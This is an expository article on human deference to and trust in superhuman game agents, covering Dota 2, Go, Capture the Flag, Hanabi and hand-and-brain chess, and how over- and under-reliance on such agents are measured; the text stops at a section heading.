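# Deference and trust among people teamed with superhuman game agents

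## How people are teamed with game agents and how their deference is measured

Computer programs have beaten world champions at chess, Go and the team video game Dota 2, and people now play alongside such programs as well as against them. A superhuman agent is a program that beats the best human players of a game under stated rules. Some people have shared a team with one, some have taken its advice during a game, and others have split every move with one. Researchers who study these pairings start by asking whether people follow a partner that plays better than they do, resist it or learn from it.

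A player defers to a superhuman game agent by letting the agent's choice replace their own. Observers disagree about how readily players do this. Some hold that players welcome a strong machine partner, others that players resist any partner they cannot understand. Some also worry that players defer too much, while others argue that a weaker player is right to follow a stronger one. Part of the disagreement comes from how deference is measured. A player who accepts nine in ten recommendations may be judging them well or may have stopped judging them, and researchers can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone.

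### Three ways of sharing a game

In a teammate arrangement, the human and the agent play on the same side, each controlling their own character or hand of cards. In Dota 2, for example, two teams of five compete, each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy's base. OpenAI, which built the agent OpenAI Five, let people control some of a team's heroes while copies of the agent controlled the rest (OpenAI, 2019). A human player in such a match shows deference through her movement, as when she joins the agents' attack even though she thinks it premature.

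Moments of deference are hard to count unless the game records them. Honor of Kings, a mobile multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game, lets players signal teammates to come to a place on the map. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, enabled their agents to send and receive these signals. Each signal marks a location and an implied task there, such as killing the dragon, and expires after 20 seconds. Either side may ignore it. The researchers could therefore count how often people responded to an agent's signals, which they call the response rate.

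In an adviser arrangement, the agent recommends and the human decides. For example, a chess player who wants to push a pawn plays a rook move instead because her engine recommends it. Chess players call such a pair a centaur, and researchers have built a similar adviser for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. Deference is easiest to measure in this arrangement because the recommendation and the decision are separate events. The most direct measure is the acceptance rate, the share of an agent's recommendations that a player adopts.

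In a divided-move arrangement, the human and the agent each make part of every move. In hand-and-brain chess, one partner, the brain, names a type of piece, and the other, the hand, chooses a move with a piece of that type. If the agent is the brain and names the knight, the human must move a knight, so the rules force the human to defer on the type of piece. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) let 21 chess players choose their role on every turn. They point out that each role keeps one part of the move and gives the other away, so the choice is not simply between control and delegation.

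The hand can also obey the brain while preferring a different move, and an onlooker who sees only the moves played cannot tell. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), which studied hand-and-brain chess between programs, distinguishes four cases. In the first, both partners prefer the same move. In the second, they prefer different moves with the same type of piece, so the hand plays its own and the brain's preference has no effect. In the other two, the brain's choice of piece rules out the hand's preferred move, and the hand plays either the move the brain preferred or a different one.

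These differences limit how widely a finding applies. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams by how the members depended on one another, who led and how they communicated. They found five distinct types of team and doubt that results from one type carry over to another. For example, ignoring a chess engine's advice is different from declining to join an agent's attack, even if researchers describe both as distrust of a machine.

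### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people work with automatic systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They distinguish it from reliance, which is the resulting behavior. In their account, beliefs about the agent shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

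People can also rely on a system without trusting it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A chess player short of time may copy an engine's move without having any opinion of the engine. High reliance in a study is therefore not enough to show high trust.

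Trust can be too high or too low. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Calibrated trust avoids both failures because it rises and falls with how reliable the agent is in the case at hand. Matching average trust to the agent's average quality is not enough. Suppose an agent plays openings superbly and endgames badly. A player who trusts it moderately throughout may have the right average, but trusts it too little in the opening and too much in the endgame. Lee and See call this low resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

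Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire. Players read statements such as "I trust the agent" and mark how far they agree, often from 1 to 7. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) tested two such scales on 409 participants, in settings that included a cooperative card game, and both distinguished better cooperation partners from worse ones. But the scales measure how players experience the cooperation, not its outcome. A player's answers can show whether she felt supported or would rather have had another partner, but not whether she followed a bad move.

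People's answers match their behaviour only loosely. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in following unexplained. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, add that a person may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with her.

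### Counting the two errors

Reliance goes wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is following the agent when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the agent when it is right. As rates:

over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

An agent might make 200 recommendations, 180 of them right and 20 wrong. If a player follows 150 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, her acceptance rate is 162 out of 200, or 81%. She rejects 30 of the 180 right recommendations, so her under-reliance is about 17%, and she follows 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so her over-reliance is 60%. Neither error can be calculated from the acceptance rate alone. A second player who follows 162 right recommendations and none of the wrong ones also has an acceptance rate of 81%, but his under-reliance is 10% and his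 over-reliance is zero.

These players differ in discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes separating this ability from how often people follow advice. The first player follows 83% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a gap of 23 percentage points. Someone who accepted 81% of recommendations at random would on average follow 81% of both right and wrong advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that when an adviser is right two times in three, people who follow it two times in three can be correct in every case or in only a third of cases, depending on which recommendations they override.

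The larger rate need not be the costlier one. Let every decision in the example offer only two moves, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right move. The player then ends with 158 right decisions, the 150 she accepted and the 8 errors she caught. That is 79%, where the agent alone would have scored 90%. In general, if the agent is right in a share p of cases, and the player has under-reliance u and over-reliance o, the pair is right in a share

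p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

and it beats the agent only when (1 − p)(1 − o) is greater than pu. With her over-reliance at 60%, the player would have had to reject fewer than 8 of the 180 right recommendations to gain anything by using her own judgement. She rejected 30. So her under-reliance of 17% cost more than her over-reliance of 60%, simply because the agent was so seldom wrong.

This calculation simplifies in two ways. First, most game positions offer many moves, so a player who turns down a bad one may pick another bad one, which makes her true result worse than the calculated one. Second, the rates count every error equally, but in chess one blunder can do more damage than thirty slightly inferior moves, so a player who catches only the blunders may still be doing well.

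Reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately can prevent misleading conclusions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance, meaning right advice followed and wrong advice overridden, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations gave no measurable help in telling good advice from bad, though the overall score alone would have suggested that they did.

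### What the player would have done alone

Even separate error rates don't show whether a player deferred to the engine, because she may have chosen the recommended move before the engine displayed it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that no one can infer reliance from the outcome when the person's first decision already matches the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same objection to studies that record only one decision, made with the advice visible.

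Suppose the player in the example had written down her own move each time before seeing the agent's. Her record might look like this.

| Recommendation | Already her own choice | Switched to it | Kept her own move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 110 | 40 | 30 | 180 |
| Wrong | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 114 | 48 | 38 | 200 |

The acceptance rate is still 81%, but she changed her mind in only 48 of 200 cases, or 24%. Alone she would have been right 126 times. In 110 of those cases the agent chose the right move too, and in the other 16 it chose a wrong one. With the agent's advice she was right 158 times, so the advice helped her a good deal, although she was still right less often than the agent.

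Published error rates use different denominators, so the same behavior by the player in the table can produce very different figures. The formula above puts her over-reliance at 60%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides only by the cases where the person at first disagreed with wrong advice, which gives 8 out of 16, or 50%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides by all initial disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong, which gives 8 out of 86, or 9%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question-answering teams, divides by all the cases where people were right to begin with, which gives 8 out of 126, or 6%. The 1.7% over-reliance reported in that last study is therefore no evidence that its teams resisted bad advice better than people in an experiment that reports 50%.

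Advice experiments now commonly record a participant's first decision before showing the advice; 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. This works in chess, where a player can commit to a move before seeing the engine's, but not in a live match of Dota 2, where play would continue while five people wrote down their intentions. When the teammates are programs, a researcher can instead run one again without its partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* did this for the hand in hand-and-brain chess and compared the team's move with the one the hand would have chosen alone. For human teammates, the nearest substitute is a set of comparable games without the agent, which gives a baseline for the match but not for individual decisions.

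It is also hard to tell when a superhuman agent is wrong. A stronger engine or a longer search can check a chess move, but nothing comparable can check a call to attack the dragon in the twelfth minute of Honor of Kings. Gao and colleagues' response rates therefore show how often people accepted the agent's calls, but not how often they accepted bad calls or rejected good ones. Experimenters can get around this by planting mistakes, since they then know which advice is bad. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests deliberately making an AI system's advice better or worse than the person's own answer and watching whether the person notices.

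### What "superhuman" covers

An agent's strength depends on the conditions under which it plays. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, counting games the humans abandoned as wins. These games used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Under those rules, OpenAI Five was superhuman as an opponent, but it had trained through self-play, playing with and against copies of itself, and OpenAI described its ability to play beside people as rudimentary.

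In Honor of Kings, teams of strong agents won fewer matches as humans replaced some of the agents. According to Gao and colleagues, the best agents surpass the top 1% of players in fine control of a character, but their broader strategy differs from people's and is hard for people to follow. The researchers set mixed teams against five agents of this standard type. Four such agents with one top-1% player won 42% of their matches, and two agents with three such players won 8%. Each human replaced a stronger player, so this drop does not prove that the agents played worse beside humans. Separating the two causes requires keeping the people the same and changing the agents, which Gao and colleagues did next. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) describes a later agent for the same game, which was given extra training to help its human partner reach the partner's own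 goals.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, an agent may play well only with copies of itself. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cite an average of 24.61 points out of 25 for the best self-play method, and explain that agents trained this way often depend on conventions that a new partner does not share. Human pairs in the games they released averaged 23.37, only 1.24 points lower.

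| Agent | Game | Arrangement | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Teammate | Superhuman against opponents, with 17 of 117 heroes |
| Agents of Gao and colleagues | Honor of Kings | Teammate, with calls that either side may ignore | Above the top 1% of players in fine control |
| Agent of *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* | Honor of Kings | Teammate | Designed to keep the abilities of the agent it started from |
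| Other-Play (learned) and SmartBot (hand-written rules) | Hanabi | Teammate | High scores with copies of itself |
| Stockfish and similar engines | Chess | Adviser | Superhuman |
| AlphaGo and its successors | Go | Adviser, mainly in study | Superhuman; AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 |
| Maia | Hand-and-brain chess | Divided-move | 1500 Elo, an intermediate club player |

The partner in Nargund and colleagues' experiment was Maia, and its makers deliberately made it weak by training it to predict human moves, including mistakes. The participants' ratings on the Elo scale of chess strength ranged from 400 to 2200, so some were much weaker than Maia and others much stronger, but the experimenters did not tell them which they were.

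## The view that strong machine teammates are welcome

Two days after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, OpenAI published a hopeful account of the same agent playing alongside people. The agent had trained only in matches between copies of itself, but testers reported that they felt supported by their bot teammates, learned from them and had fun. Because turning a competitive system into a cooperative one had taken so little effort, OpenAI expected that future AI systems could be very beneficial to people, "given active development effort".

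This argument rests on how little OpenAI did to make its agents good teammates. If agents trained without humans are already pleasant to play with, agents trained to be teammates should be better, and later work on Honor of Kings set out to train such agents. Results from two other games seem to support the same conclusion. Go professionals who alternated moves with DeepMind's AlphaGo praised it afterwards. In a DeepMind experiment with another game, participants who didn't know which teammates were human rated the agents as more collaborative than the humans.

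### A team of copies with people in it

In an ordinary Dota 2 match, five copies of one neural network control a team's five heroes. Berner and colleagues explain that each copy keeps its own memory of the match. All five receive nearly the same information because teammates share their view of the map, and one extra input indicates which hero a copy controls. The copies don't send each other messages. A person can therefore take over one hero while the other copies play as before.

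OpenAI held an exhibition match between mixed teams of humans and bots at the event where its agent beat the champions. The broadcaster Sheever and a partner, Blitz, played against Capitalist and ODPixel, two other well-known figures in the game. Each pair had three bots on its side, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. OpenAI had considered such a match for an earlier tournament but assumed the bots would need special training. The bots received none, and OpenAI was surprised at how well they managed.

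The surprise was reasonable, because Hanabi agents trained by self-play often struggle with new partners. Dota 2 probably depends less than Hanabi on reading a partner's hints. A human who misunderstands the bots' plans can still win fights and defend buildings, and the bots keep their individual skill whatever she does. OpenAI also randomised the heroes and some of their equipment during training, so the bots had experience of many different situations, though not of playing with an unfamiliar kind of teammate.

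Both sides in the exhibition match were mixed teams with three bots each, so a mixed team was bound to win. The result therefore cannot show that the mixed teams were good, or that OpenAI Five remained superhuman when playing beside people.

The testers' praise is also hard to weigh. OpenAI did not publish how many testers there were, how it chose them or what it asked them. Three of the four exhibition players had already been involved with the project. OpenAI (2018) records that Blitz and Capitalist had played against an earlier version the previous August, in a match that ODPixel helped to commentate. Their praise may have been sincere, but people whom a laboratory invites to try its famous agent are likely to be more curious and more forgiving than players who unexpectedly find a bot on their team.

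### The bot that "believed in me"

After the exhibition match, Sheever said that a bot playing the hero Viper had died trying to help her after she made a poor decision. She imagined it assuming that she knew what she was doing. "He believed in me," she said, adding that she did not often get this from human teammates.

The bot had no model of Sheever that could support such a belief. No human had taken part in its training, and nothing in that training taught it to treat a person differently from another copy of itself. It had learned to play with teammates as good as itself. When a teammate like that advances, the attack is usually sound and joining it usually helps. A bot that follows a human into a mistake is probably doing what worked with its copies.

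The sacrifice has a similar explanation. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* describes a training setting called "team spirit", which determines how much weight each bot's training gives to its own rewards and to the team's. A bot trained to increase the team's reward will sacrifice its own hero when that is likely to help the team.

Sheever was right that the bot acted as though she knew what she was doing, but it would have done the same for a beginner. In Lee and See's terms, its reliance on her was badly calibrated because it did not vary with how well she played. She still took it as a compliment. People can feel trusted by a machine that has made no judgement of them, and the feeling may make them like the machine more.

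Her story also reverses the usual direction of deference, since the machine followed the human, who was wrong. This is evidence that people enjoy a partner who backs them up, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the partner's judgement over their own, because the bot had not prompted her to. She was also comparing the bot with human teammates. Strangers in online games often blame each other for lost fights, so a bot that never does this starts with an advantage unrelated to its strength.

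### What players chose in Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI held an event called Arena, where the public could play against OpenAI Five or alongside it. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reproduces OpenAI's tally, in which OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, people played 35,466 cooperative games, and 30,937 people took part in all. Cooperative games made up 83% of the total, so at first sight, people who could choose between playing against a superhuman agent and playing with it mostly chose to play with it.

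The difference between the competitive and cooperative modes is smaller when counted in players instead of games. techyes' *Openai five dota 2 arena play against with bots* explains that a competitive game needed a full human team, whereas one person could join the bots in a cooperative game. Ten friends playing once each could therefore produce two competitive games or ten cooperative ones. WIN.gg reports how many people tried each mode.

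| | Competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Games, by OpenAI's tally | 7,257 | 35,466 |
| Players, according to WIN.gg | 15,019 | 18,689 |
| Published win rate | 99.4% for the bots | None |

The player counts for the two modes add up to 2,771 more than OpenAI's total, which suggests that about that many people tried both. About 60% of all players tried the cooperative mode and 49% tried the competitive one, which is a mild preference for cooperation.

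Other published figures differ for similar reasons. GamesBeat credits OpenAI Five with only 4,075 wins, which equals the 7,215 minus the 3,140 games that Berner and colleagues say humans abandoned. Leaving out those games gives a win rate of 99.0%, so it hardly affects the agent's record. GamesBeat's figure of 39,356 players is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's 30,937.

The cooperative mode may have been popular for reasons that don't require trust in the bots. People gave up in 43% of competitive games, some as soon as the two sides had picked their heroes, so players may have joined the bots simply to avoid a quick defeat by an opponent that wins 99 games in 100. The cooperative mode also spared them the trouble of finding four other people to play with.

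OpenAI designed Arena to find out whether the public could reliably beat the agent, not to study cooperation. Of the 3,193 teams, 29 beat it at least once, and one of them did so ten times. The 99.4% figure covers only these competitive games, so it does not measure how the bots performed with human teammates. OpenAI had also switched off the bots' learning for the event, so they did not adapt to the people on their team. Players spent an average of two and a half hours with OpenAI Five, according to GamesBeat, which is long enough for a first impression but too short to show whether they would still want it as a teammate once the novelty wore off.

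### Strange moves from a partner

Many who watched OpenAI Five found its play odd. Irpan (2019), a blogger who followed the matches, wrote that the bot "does play weird", even though it wins. His example was that it buys back early, spending gold to revive a dead hero immediately, while experienced players usually save the gold. *OpenAI's Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories* quotes Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, on how opponents reacted in test games: "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose."

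Unlike an opponent, a teammate has to decide whether to play along with a bot's strange move, and may have only a few seconds to do so. Irpan and Brockman's test players were watching or opposing the bots, so their reactions do not show how often teammates were confused. But those reactions make it unlikely that teammates always found the bots' intentions easy to read. OpenAI's summary of its testers' impressions does not mention this problem.

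A partner's confusion can be seen more closely in Go. On 26 May 2017, at a summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, two leading professionals each teamed with a copy of AlphaGo in a format called Pair Go. Gu Li and his copy played black, Lian Xiao and his played white, and the partners on each side took turns placing stones. Unlike in hand-and-brain chess, each partner chose whole moves, but a professional who disliked AlphaGo's last move still had to continue from it.

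The version of AlphaGo at Wuzhen was superhuman. It had won 60 online games in a row against professionals and had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top player, twice that week. But AlphaGo played on both sides of the Pair Go match, as OpenAI's system did in its exhibition match, so the result cannot show whether AlphaGo paired with a human was still superhuman.

The professionals spoke warmly of AlphaGo afterwards. In Google (2017), the organiser's press report, Lian Xiao said that the program could bring more imagination and creativity into the game, and compared it to a human player from several hundred years in the future. He did not think it was invincible, though, and saw room for improvement. Gu Li, who lost, expected to learn a lot from its surprising moves.

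The game went less smoothly than these remarks suggest. CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017) reports that the rules barred the partners from discussing their plans. After about 20 minutes, AlphaGo started to make moves that broke with Go tradition, and both professionals hesitated for a long time. Lian used up his hour of thinking time and then had to play each move within a minute. Even the commentators admitted they could not follow what was happening.

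The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), which adapts a report by DeepMind, gives a milder account, in which the partners agreed with each other's moves but sometimes surprised each other. The two accounts are compatible, because a professional can be puzzled by his partner's move and still conclude, after ten minutes' thought, that it was good. Lian's long thinking also suggests that he was trying to work out what AlphaGo intended instead of just trusting it. Later in the game he found a weakness in black's position on the left side of the board, and his team went on to win.

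Reports from the time do not support a story that one professional in the match rejected his AlphaGo partner's proposal to resign. That would be a rare recorded case of a player overruling a superhuman agent. Google writes that Gu Li and his AlphaGo resigned, CGTN writes that Lian's team forced Gu to give up, and the American Go Association mentions only that the game ended by resignation.

The Wuzhen game shows that people can enjoy playing with a partner they do not understand. Both men were puzzled for much of the game, and both were glad to have played it. However, they were guests at a public celebration of AlphaGo, speaking after a single friendly game in which a mistake mattered little. A player who has to rely on a baffling partner in a tournament may enjoy it less.

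### Teammates without labels

Participants in DeepMind's Capture the Flag experiment were not told which players were machines, which removes the most obvious source of flattery. In this mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. For *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) recruited 40 people with experience of such games. After two practice games, each person played seven games with randomly assigned teammates and opponents, some human and some machine. The players were not allowed to communicate.

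Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind trained 30 different agents together and kept changing who played with whom. Jaderberg said in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* (Lu, 2019) that when DeepMind had trained agents in fixed pairs, one sometimes became a freeloader that sat in a corner and did nothing. Changing partners made freeloading less rewarding, and may also have prepared the agents to play with unfamiliar teammates such as humans.

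The agents were much stronger than the participants. Two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than two agents. But DeepMind did not test the agents against champions, so they do not count as superhuman in the sense used here. In a separate study, two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, won a quarter of their games against a pair of agents after twelve hours of practice. On one fixed map, they learned to win consistently. A human and an agent together did better than two humans. Among the 40 participants, the only ones who beat a pair of agents had an agent as a teammate, and even these mixed teams had only an estimated 5% chance of winning.

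Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag* that participants surveyed after the games rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. This finding favours the hopeful view, but they give neither the scores nor the wording of the question. Lu goes further and writes that the players preferred AI teammates. Czarnecki suggested this was because the agents were more cooperative and more focused on the goal.

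The agents were not labelled as machines, so the novelty of a machine partner or a wish to please its makers cannot easily explain these ratings. This makes the survey better evidence than the praise from Dota 2 or Go. However, an observant participant could have guessed which players were machines, because the original agents hit their targets 80% of the time, against 48% for humans, and reacted to a newly visible opponent in less than half the time humans took. Lu reports that the researchers hid the fast reactions by adding a delay of 267 milliseconds, but Jaderberg and colleagues describe the delayed agents as part of a further study, so it is unclear which agents the participants rated.

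The ban on communication also favored the agents, because human teammates usually coordinate by talking. The two games testers beat the agents on the fixed map by drawing maps and planning their routes together aloud. The participants were comparing the agents with human strangers, and neither could talk to them. An agent that captures more flags may also have seemed more collaborative simply because it helped them win.

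A participant could rate an agent highly while almost never deferring to it. She could leave it to fetch the flag, go her own way for five minutes and still call it a fine teammate. To measure deference, the researchers would have had to record when the two were heading for different places and which of them changed course. They did track how often the agents followed a teammate, a habit that became prominent midway through training and then mostly disappeared as the agents learned to divide the work instead.

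## The view that players resist partners they cannot understand

Partners in the card game Hanabi cannot ignore each other, whereas a Capture the Flag player could act independently for five minutes and still rate her teammate highly. In two-player Hanabi, the partners build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and share a score of up to 25. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so she sees her partner's cards but not her own. On her turn she can play a card, discard one or give a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in her partner's hand. The rules forbid any other communication. The pair starts with eight hints and gets one back by discarding a card or playing a 5. A third misplayed card ends the game.

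With so few hints, players need each one to convey more than its literal content. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much more, using 425 online games between people. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. By this calculation, 31.4% of plays should have failed, but only 5.3% did. Even the card that looked safest on each of those turns would have failed 15.6% of the time, so caution alone cannot explain the difference. The players were probably using conventions shared among regular players to help them infer why their partner had chosen a particular hint at that moment.

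A Hanabi player defers when she takes her partner's hint as a signal to play a card she cannot identify, and plays it. She can do this only if she believes she knows what the hint meant. If people resist strong partners because they cannot understand them, the resistance should be easy to see in this game.

### The experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues paired 29 adults with two programs. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, including common human conventions. Other-Play learned the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), and its designers intended it to play well with unfamiliar partners. After a practice game, each participant played three games with each program. Participants did not know which program they were playing with, and the researchers varied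 the order. The highest scorer won an extra $50.

The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and to be the more popular partner, but neither happened. The difference in scores was well within chance (p = 0.709, which means that two equally good partners would produce a difference at least this large about 71% of the time). One program may still have been the better partner, because scores varied a great deal and a study of 29 people playing three games with each program could easily miss a difference of a point or two.

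Participants' preferences were much clearer. When they compared the two programs on eight questions at the end, on average they favoured SmartBot on seven, including which they preferred, trusted more, understood better, found more reliable and thought the better Hanabi player. They were divided only on mental workload. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot, but the paper itself reports only an average preference.

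The result for trust was weaker when participants rated each program separately. After every game they marked how far they agreed with "I do not trust the agent", and their answers did not differ significantly between the programs. Asking people to choose between two partners may reveal a preference that does not show up in separate ratings, but it may also exaggerate a small one.

Siu and colleagues divided participants into 19 experts and 10 novices by how strongly they agreed that they were experienced in Hanabi. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally, but experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort, how well the team was playing, and how well player and agent understood each other. Most of these differences were large, at more than one standard deviation.

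The researchers suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. They note that experience correlated with higher scores in SmartBot games but not reliably in Other-Play games. However, the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, barely differ. This explanation is not well established, although the experts' dislike of the partner is. Experienced players have also rejected an agent's advice in Diplomacy, a game with quite different demands.

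### High scorers who disliked the agent, and players who gave up

Three participants scored 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice. All three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot, which is surprising given their totals over three games, out of a possible 75.

| Participant | Self-rated experience, 1–7 | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|
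| 6 | 7 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 7 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 6 | 70 | 35 |

Practice does not explain these totals. Participants generally scored higher in their second set of games, but participants 6 and 20 had played with Other-Play first. All three rejected the partner with which they had scored higher.

The players may still have judged Other-Play correctly. Anyone picked out for an exceptional game with it probably had some luck, such as an easy deck, and three games are too few to average the luck out. A player could finish with 24 points, remember several hints that made no sense, and reasonably expect the next game to go worse. Still, the three cases show that a good result alone does not make people want to play with a partner again.

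Participants' comments showed that Other-Play often seemed undemanding because they had stopped trying to work with it, so a low workload rating may not mean that it made the task easier. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away," and after several ignored hints a participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." MIT reports that experts gave up more often than others, and that one participant blamed the agent's play for a headache.

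A participant who has given up still takes her turns but stops trying to work out what the agent's hints mean. The game record therefore does not show her refusing to follow the agent, and neither an acceptance rate nor a workload questionnaire would reveal this form of under-reliance. It also lowers the team's score, so the score with Other-Play reflects both the agent's play and the effect of that play on its partner's effort.

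Ross Allen, one of the researchers, told MIT that people might trust the agent if it could explain a strange move afterwards, even if its decisions stayed the same. Explanations might teach a player the agent's conventions, so that she plays better with it. But they might only reassure her, in which case she would trust the agent more even though it was no better a partner.

### Where private conventions come from

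An agent that trains only with copies of itself can learn to use any action to mean anything. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card. The code works because all the copies learn it together, but nothing in the training favours a code that an outsider could guess, and a second training run may produce a different one. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate runs scored only slightly more than zero when paired with each other.

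Hu, Lerer and colleagues designed Other-Play to remove codes of this kind (*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2020). They explain the idea with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they win 1 point for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together agree on one of the nine and win a full point. But strangers who choose at random among the nine match one time in nine, and win 0.11 on average. The sensible choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

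Other-Play finds such choices by relabelling the game at random during training. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so the agent practises with a copy for which red may be green and blue may be yellow. Formally, the method looks for the strategy π that maximises

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two partners' parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling. A rule such as "blue means play the leftmost card" fails under this training because the partner may see blue as another colour.

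Other-Play still allows conventions that do not depend on labels. Swapping the colours does not change the numbers, so an agent can still learn that a number hint means "play this card", and Other-Play agents regularly do. A partner that uses colour hints for this purpose will misunderstand these agents. Some Other-Play agents also use a colour hint to signal that they will discard the fifth card, which a human partner could discover only by watching many games. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that when several incompatible strategies do equally well under Other-Play's test, the method has no consistent way to choose between them.

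Other-Play also assumes that the partner has prepared in the same way, which human players have not. They often agree on conventions before a game and discuss mistakes afterwards, but participants in the 2021 experiment had no chance to do either with the agent.

In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), a level 1 agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had been random, so it learns only their literal content. Suppose a partner points out a green card. Under a convention, the hint might also mean that the card is safe to play, but the agent learns from it only that the card is green. The agent still plans on the assumption that both partners will act sensibly from now on, so it has a reason to give useful hints.

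A small game illustrates the difference. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Agents trained by self-play use the light, but in some training runs "on" means dog and in others it means cat. When agents from different runs play together, they win 10 points about half the time and lose 10 otherwise, so their average score is near zero. Off-Belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

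Higher levels restore some inference in a controlled way. A level 2 agent interprets its partner as a level 1 agent, which shares useful facts, and each further level builds on the one below. In principle, every training run arrives at the same strategy. The researchers tested these agents with Clone Bot, a program that stands in for human players by imitating moves from human games.

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained copies | With Clone Bot |
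|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, trained by self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play agents had largely learned to play with each other, but not with people. Level 1 of Off-Belief Learning, which uses no conventions, scores lower than Other-Play when each is paired with copies of itself, but much higher when each is paired with Clone Bot, which imitates a human player. Clone Bot cannot get annoyed or give up, so Other-Play's low score with it must come from misunderstanding.

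### What 241 players preferred

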